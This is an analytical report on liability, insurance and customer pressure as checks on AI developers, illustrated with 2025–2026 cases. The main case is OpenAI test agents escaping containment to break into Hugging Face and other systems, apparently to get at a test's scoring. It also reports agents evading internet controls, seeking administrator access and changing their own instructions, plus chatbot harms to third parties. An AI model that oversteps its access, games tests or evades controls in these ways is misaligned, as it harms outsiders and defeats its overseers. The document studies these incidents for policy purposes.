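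The exclusions would make little difference to the broker, because electronic data already doesn't count as tangible property under the standard policy. They matter more when an AI system contributes to a physical accident, such as a warehouse fire that spreads next door. The neighbour can still sue, but may not get paid if the warehouse owner has no cover and few assets.

The broker might have its own insurance against lost data. That would compensate the broker without putting any pressure on the developer, unless the insurer sought to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Insurers often have the right to do this, and an insurer with a hundred small claims involving the same agent has more reason to investigate than any single victim.

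Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making policyholders pay part of each loss, charging riskier ones more, monitoring them and refusing to cover those who don't meet a safety standard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

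In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system is expected to cause outsiders losses of 100, but the company has so few assets that it expects to pay only 10 of that. A precaution would reduce the expected losses by 60, which saves the company 6 if it has no insurance. The table shows whether the company takes the precaution at two costs. In the insured cases, the policy covers all the losses.

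| Company's insurance | Precaution costs 5 | Precaution costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes it | Doesn't take it |
| Same premium whatever the company does | Doesn't take it | Doesn't take it |
| Premium falls with the expected losses | Takes it | Takes it |

As Shavell found for compulsory insurance, the result depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If it can, the company still wouldn't choose to buy full insurance, because the premium would be at least 40 even with the precaution, and without insurance the company expects to pay only 10. The companies whose behaviour insurance could improve most are therefore the least likely to want it, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

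According to the article, there is less room for improvement in accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because market forces already work alongside liability there, and the most room in catastrophic accidents that hurt other people. Insurers may therefore be most useful where customer pressure is weakest. The article suggests a law requiring cover for catastrophic risks but not routine ones, because AI developers are unlikely to buy suitable insurance by default.

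Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few largest developers. In other industries, insurers competing for business have charged too little for risk or encouraged policyholders to hide information, and a single insurer would have less need to do either. The insurer would preferably be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so each developer would lose money if another were careless. The law would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer it alone owned, since it would then be judging its own safety. But a mutual that inspects its owners might also go easy on all of them, much as auditors in Gujarat wrote lenient reports on the factories that paid them. The article comes from an employee of a company that insures AI risks, though that company did not fund the research.

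A policy has a limit, so even compulsory insurance can't fully cover a large enough harm. Its main advantage for extreme risks is that the insurer looks at the developer's precautions before anything goes wrong. How well this works depends on whether the insurer can judge those precautions and price a kind of accident that has never happened.

### When liability makes it cheaper not to know

Ramakrishnan objects that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and from telling anyone what they find, because a developer's own report of a danger may later help victims win in court. The objection applies to most of these rules. This effect is particularly worrying for advanced AI because, as Ramakrishnan says, society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers.

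Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new agent has a flaw that would cost outsiders 100. A test costing 1 would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost 30. Testing, and fixing any flaw found, costs 7 on average, while doing nothing costs outsiders 20 on average, so the developer should test. But suppose also that victims could prove their case only one time in five if the developer had never tested, because there would be no record of what it knew. Without the test, the developer would then expect to pay only 4 in damages, which is 3 less than the average cost of testing and fixing.

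The problem also arises under strict liability, because a victim still has to show that the system caused the harm, which is harder when the developer has kept few logs. If victims again succeeded only one time in five, the developer would make the same choice as under negligence.

Abolishing liability wouldn't solve the problem in this example, because the developer would expect to pay nothing and would still not test. The objection is stronger where a developer would have tested even without liability, for its customers' sake or because its staff were worried. Liability might lead its lawyers to advise against asking certain questions or writing down the answers.

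One response is to make developers worse off if they don't test their models. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep records of their tests and their models' behavior for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could assume that they would have counted against it. In the example, the developer will test once victims can win more than 35% of cases without its records. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence works similarly, but it can't provide test results if nobody ran the test.

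Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts making sure developers investigate risks properly and reduce them. The developer could no longer save money by skipping the test, and liability would still give it a reason to fix what the test revealed. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar combination in their model, where mandatory testing makes up for liability that the developer can't pay in full. The Gujarat trial supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the testers.

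Regulators would have to know which tests to require. That is possible for familiar dangers, such as agents that log in to servers without permission, and a standard test for those would have protected the broker better than any claim it could bring afterwards. Developers will usually be the first to see warning signs of dangers that nobody has thought of, but they need a reason to investigate and report them. A rule that protected honest reports from use in court might help outsiders more than the extra damages they could win by using those reports.

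## Recorded cases in which AI systems harmed people who had bought nothing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The case closely resembles that of the freight company and the customs broker, except that the agents weren't working for a customer. In other cases, what a customer did with an AI system hurt outsiders. The records of these cases are incomplete, and many of the details come from lawsuits that no court has decided.

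### How much of the harm falls on outsiders

No published count of AI incidents seems to separate victims who were the developer's customers from victims who weren't. Entries in incident databases can also have too little detail to tell the two groups apart. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, reports that no customer data was stolen. But according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article that relays NBC News, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Both reports could be true if the agents accessed the data without stealing it. Anyone counting victims would still have to decide whether to include the owners of those datasets.

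OpenAI's own figures are hard to add up because one counts losses of control and another counts organisations notified. The company told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. By 26 September OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A single loss of control can affect many organisations or stay within OpenAI's own network.

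A third, far larger figure appears in Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026), a Hungarian report on two lawsuits against OpenAI. According to the report, Florida's prosecutors claim that an investigation found tens of thousands of cases in which AI systems tried to get around safety limits, leave test environments or change their own instructions. Most of these attempts may have hurt nobody.

Expert opinion can partly fill the gap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

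The experts rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For nearly every risk, the median rating was 4 or 5 both for people who use AI and for "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to decisions made with AI. Developers of general-purpose AI typically got 3 or 4. The experts also rated responsibility on a similar scale. These developers got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and regulators did for most. Affected stakeholders usually got 2 or 3.

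This gap between exposure and responsibility gives only limited support to the argument about outsiders, because the experts thought users were about as vulnerable as everyone else. If they are right, customers have plenty of reasons to demand safer systems. The categories also don't match the division between buyers and outsiders, because an employee may use a system her employer bought, and the "affected stakeholders" include some consumers.

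The ratings measure exposure and sensitivity to harm, so they can't be turned into shares of the losses. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Some had nominated themselves for the survey, and Saeri and colleagues accept that these experts may worry more about AI than others. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

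Saeri and colleagues also asked about catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause one by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Experts on a risk tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a good record in forecasting, so these figures may be too high. But if even part of the difference between them is real, companies and governments are passing up a large reduction in risk that cost-effective precautions would bring.

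### Harm during testing

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated it and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how OpenAI's test was scored. Hugging Face said the aim was to get the answers to the test. On either account, no customer stood to gain from the break-in, and no customer was given work that they could reject afterwards.

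The agents reached internal datasets and credentials (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face said that the models, applications and software packages on its platform were unaffected. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf says in a Finnish report, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, that the agents stole no critical data.

Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack, and safeguards meant to stop AI customers from hacking others made this harder. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code because they couldn't tell an investigation from an attack. The company had to use an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions.

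OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days after the attack, when the victim, Hugging Face, told it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue. He asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help developers and researchers build better defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote about them. Unlike the customs broker, a company like Hugging Face can at least make demands in public and expect reporters to listen.

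The agents had also found login details that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally left exposed on the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Those users had been careless, like the broker with its default password, but they didn't know they were involved and had no dealings with OpenAI over the test either.

California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits them during training and experiments. If so, the models had the fewest safeguards when there were no customers to complain. Switching some safeguards off is sensible, because developers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But protecting outsiders then depends entirely on keeping the test isolated from outside systems, and customers have little reason to pay for better isolation.

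There were victims before Hugging Face. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents that came to light after July include a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. California alleges that in June OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, one of which handled health data, according to Infostart. A patient whose details are on such a site is two steps removed from any contract with OpenAI and cannot realistically move her records elsewhere.

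OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told the affected organisations what it found. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that they included government bodies and universities, partly because models doing research are often sent to authoritative sources. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the US departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

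Some of this harm was minor. In what OpenAI calls "agent spam", models posted material on other people's websites, for example by using public wiki pages as message boards, and somebody else had to clean it up. OpenAI generally withholds victims' names when it thinks they need protection, and lets them decide whether to go public. This is considerate towards a hacked organisation, but it prevents customers from judging how much harm was done.

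KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and that one of the models had made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

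### Harm through a user

A user who hurts somebody with the help of an AI system often has no wish to prevent the harm or is in no state to do so. Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, died in August 2025 when her son killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT, which her son used, had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. If the allegation is true, the product harmed him as well, but he was hardly in a position to notice a fault and switch to another product.

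A mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 raises the issue of warnings. *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a reddogsecurity blog post that cites no sources, reports that the attacker killed eight other people and then died. According to the post, OpenAI had suspended her account eight months earlier because of disturbing content, but had decided that the content didn't meet its threshold for telling the authorities. The suspension stopped her from using that account, but only a report to the police could have alerted the people she might hurt.

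Customer pressure doesn't clearly favour reporting conversations to the police. Users want privacy, and a developer that reported every disturbing conversation would put many harmless people at risk of a police visit. Somebody has to weigh these people's interests against those of possible victims, who don't know to ask for a report.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Only the claim about hurting or killing others concerns harm to people other than users. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. The states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and filed large identical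 passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), so the suits shouldn't count as eight separate findings.

The loss can be purely financial. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million, according to reddogsecurity. The insurer alleges that a former beneficiary used ChatGPT to draft 44 legal motions, citing court decisions that don't exist, and that it spent about $300,000 on lawyers to answer them, or almost $7,000 per motion. Writing a motion with a chatbot costs next to nothing, so the user had little reason to file fewer, though he might have preferred accurate citations.

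In the case of sexualised images, the harm is what the user wants. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures. The people in the photographs could be targeted even if they had never used Grok. xAI first responded by limiting the image tool on the social network X to paying subscribers. Several days later, after regulators in more than one country had begun to investigate, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. At least one of the women sued.

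Charging for the tool probably reduced the number of pictures and made the people who produced them easier to trace, and it also limited the tool to paying customers. This is the clearest real example of the conflict between customers and outsiders described earlier, because a version of Grok that refused such requests was worse for the users who wanted the pictures and better for the people shown in them.

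### Who has been made to pay

Few of the people harmed in these cases seem to have received any money, and the lawsuits over escaped agents aren't meant to compensate them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reports that the group seeks no damages and that Hugging Face isn't a party. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

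Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Infostart, the attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety limits that an outside party has approved, and from claiming that its products are safe.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that people who use the internet "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, which is the economic argument about externalities.

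California is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, any profits gained from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total about $400,000. A developer could treat that as a minor cost of testing. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled user as a violation, and giving up profits could cost far more than any penalty.

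OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle Massachusetts's accusation that its lending models put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, as reddogsecurity describes. The settlement also required Earnest to test its models for such effects every year. The applicants wanted to be the lender's customers, but they hadn't chosen its models and couldn't see how they worked. The pressure on Earnest came from a state applying its ordinary consumer law, rather than from borrowers taking their loans elsewhere.

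### What made the developers respond

At least once, customers have left an AI company because of possible harm to other people. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Defense Department after Anthropic had refused terms that it feared would allow mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and Anthropic's app, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days, OpenAI revised the agreement to strengthen its limits on domestic surveillance. Some of the customers who left may have feared for their own privacy, but they can't all have expected to be targets, so their leaving is evidence that customers care about others.

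The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have caused a similar exodus. One likely reason is that customers had no better alternative. In February a rival had publicly refused what OpenAI accepted, but in July the same rival disclosed break-ins of its own within days. A customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta over the attack would have moved to another company whose agents had broken into other people's systems.

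Sales are a poor guide to whether customers minded, because the market is growing so quickly. Suppose a developer's revenue would have doubled in a year, but a tenth of its customers leave in disgust after an attack on strangers. If all its customers spend the same amount, revenue still rises by 80%, and nobody looking at the total would notice the protest. A fall in revenue would be equally hard to interpret if a competitor had just released a better model.

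Investment figures have a similar weakness. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, but investors had probably committed most of that money before they heard about Hugging Face. The delay to OpenAI's stock-market listing, which Infostart attributes to safety concerns, is more informative. Investors can worry about agents that could bring lawsuits or a ban on training without caring about strangers, so they can pressure a developer over legal risks before any court has ruled.

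Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman told a conference in November that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to work only on safety. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused more training in September after another agent got past its internet controls. These measures delayed products that customers would have paid for, which suggests that OpenAI took them for some reason other than immediate sales.

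OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. An agent with that fault could harm its user as well as strangers, so OpenAI had good reason to hold the model back for its customers' sake alone.

OpenAI was also protecting itself. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A developer in that position wants better containment even if it doesn't care what happens beyond its network. Better containment also helps outsiders, because an agent that can't get out of its test environment can't hurt anyone outside it. But the developer's interest extends only to its own systems, and a barrier that kept agents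 away from its critical systems but let them reach the internet would protect it just as well.

Staff also put pressure on the company, and they know things that customers don't. In its complaint, California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. David Robinson, one of OpenAI's senior safety staff, resigned and then, in The Atlantic, criticised its approach to safety testing. Engineers are hard to replace, so their threat to leave can hurt a developer more than losing a few thousand subscriptions. Staff pressure works only if employees learn of the danger and feel free to speak, and California accuses OpenAI of discouraging them from speaking. OpenAI denies the state's general description of its conduct.

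Other companies reacted partly by defending their own freedom to operate. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. Dozens also formed an alliance, led by Nvidia, to develop open-source tools against cyberattacks. Better defences would help future victims, but they leave much of the work of preventing harm to the people who might suffer it, which California objects to.

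Altman defends OpenAI's general approach by arguing that some risks appear only when people use a product in the real world, so the way to make AI safe is to release it gradually. This argument is strong for faults that users notice and report, but much weaker for harm that the user never sees and for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the main model involved had any users. In those cases developers learn from the outsiders who get hurt, if those outsiders can find out who was responsible.

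### Reputation or fear of the law

The most serious reply to the argument from these cases is that a developer's reputation protects outsiders even if its customers are entirely selfish. Customers can't see how careful a developer is, so they may treat harm to strangers as a sign that they could be harmed too.

Suppose an agent is worth 100 more to a business than its price. The agent will do the business no harm if its developer is careful, but will cause an expected loss of 200 if the developer is careless. A manager who thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is careless expects a loss of 20 and a net gain of 80. He then reads that the developer's agents have attacked a stranger, and raises his estimate to 60%. His expected loss is now 120, which is more than the 100 he would gain, so he cancels the contract, although he has lost nothing and may not care about the stranger. A developer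 that foresees this will try not to hurt strangers.

This mechanism is plausible, and the basic argument about customer pressure leaves it out. But it depends on the manager seeing the stranger's loss as a warning that he could suffer one too. OpenAI said that the July incident hadn't affected customer data or its commercial services. If the manager concludes that only experimental models without safeguards behave like that, his estimate of his own risk may hardly change. He may also conclude that every developer has the same problem, so he would gain nothing by switching.

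A customer also has to hear about the harm before he can react to it. According to SGGP, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control, so customers couldn't react to the rest. Concern for reputation may even discourage disclosure, just as liability can discourage testing, because a developer that expects to lose customers whenever it reports an incident has a reason to report fewer.

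OpenAI's reputation was already at stake before July. California alleges that the company had repeatedly assured users and the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. A company makes such promises because it thinks somebody values them. If the allegations are true, customers couldn't tell that OpenAI was breaking its promises, so the promises protected its reputation but not Hugging Face. Nobody knows how many other incidents OpenAI's concern for its reputation had prevented.

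The order of events doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to customers or to the threat of legal action. It paused training in August and September and had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the first of the lawsuits over escaped agents, so the suits can't have caused those decisions. But its lawyers could have expected lawsuits before any were filed. California's attorney general said in September that he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

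Altman has described the pressures on OpenAI in terms of politics and public opinion. He said that people accuse the company of trying to capture its regulators or slow down innovation if it talks too much about precautions, and ask it not to kill everyone if it talks only about speed. Public opinion can affect a company through its customers, its staff or the politicians who regulate it, and these remarks don't show which of them matters most.

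Better evidence would come from situations in which customers' opinions and the law point in different directions.

| What to observe | If customers' opinions matter most | If fear of the law matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions after a court or legislature limits developers' liability | They stay in place | They weaken |
| Precautions in countries with many customers but little enforcement | As strong as elsewhere | Weaker than elsewhere |
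| Questions that large customers ask before they sign | Many about containment during testing | Few about anything except their own data |

The first comparison may become possible fairly soon. If Illinois passed SB 3444, its bill to limit developers' liability, or if the courts dismissed the cases against OpenAI, the legal threat would shrink while customers stayed the same. Engineers who moved to safety work might then go back to building products. The test would be imperfect, because other states could still sue and staff would still object.

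The third comparison needs no change in the law. Large companies send suppliers long security questionnaires before they buy, and anyone with access to these could check whether they cover what a developer's agents might do to other people during a test. A developer that regularly lost contracts because of its answers would have a commercial reason to protect those people. If the questions cover only the buyer's own data, a developer can answer all of them well and still have agents that break into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.
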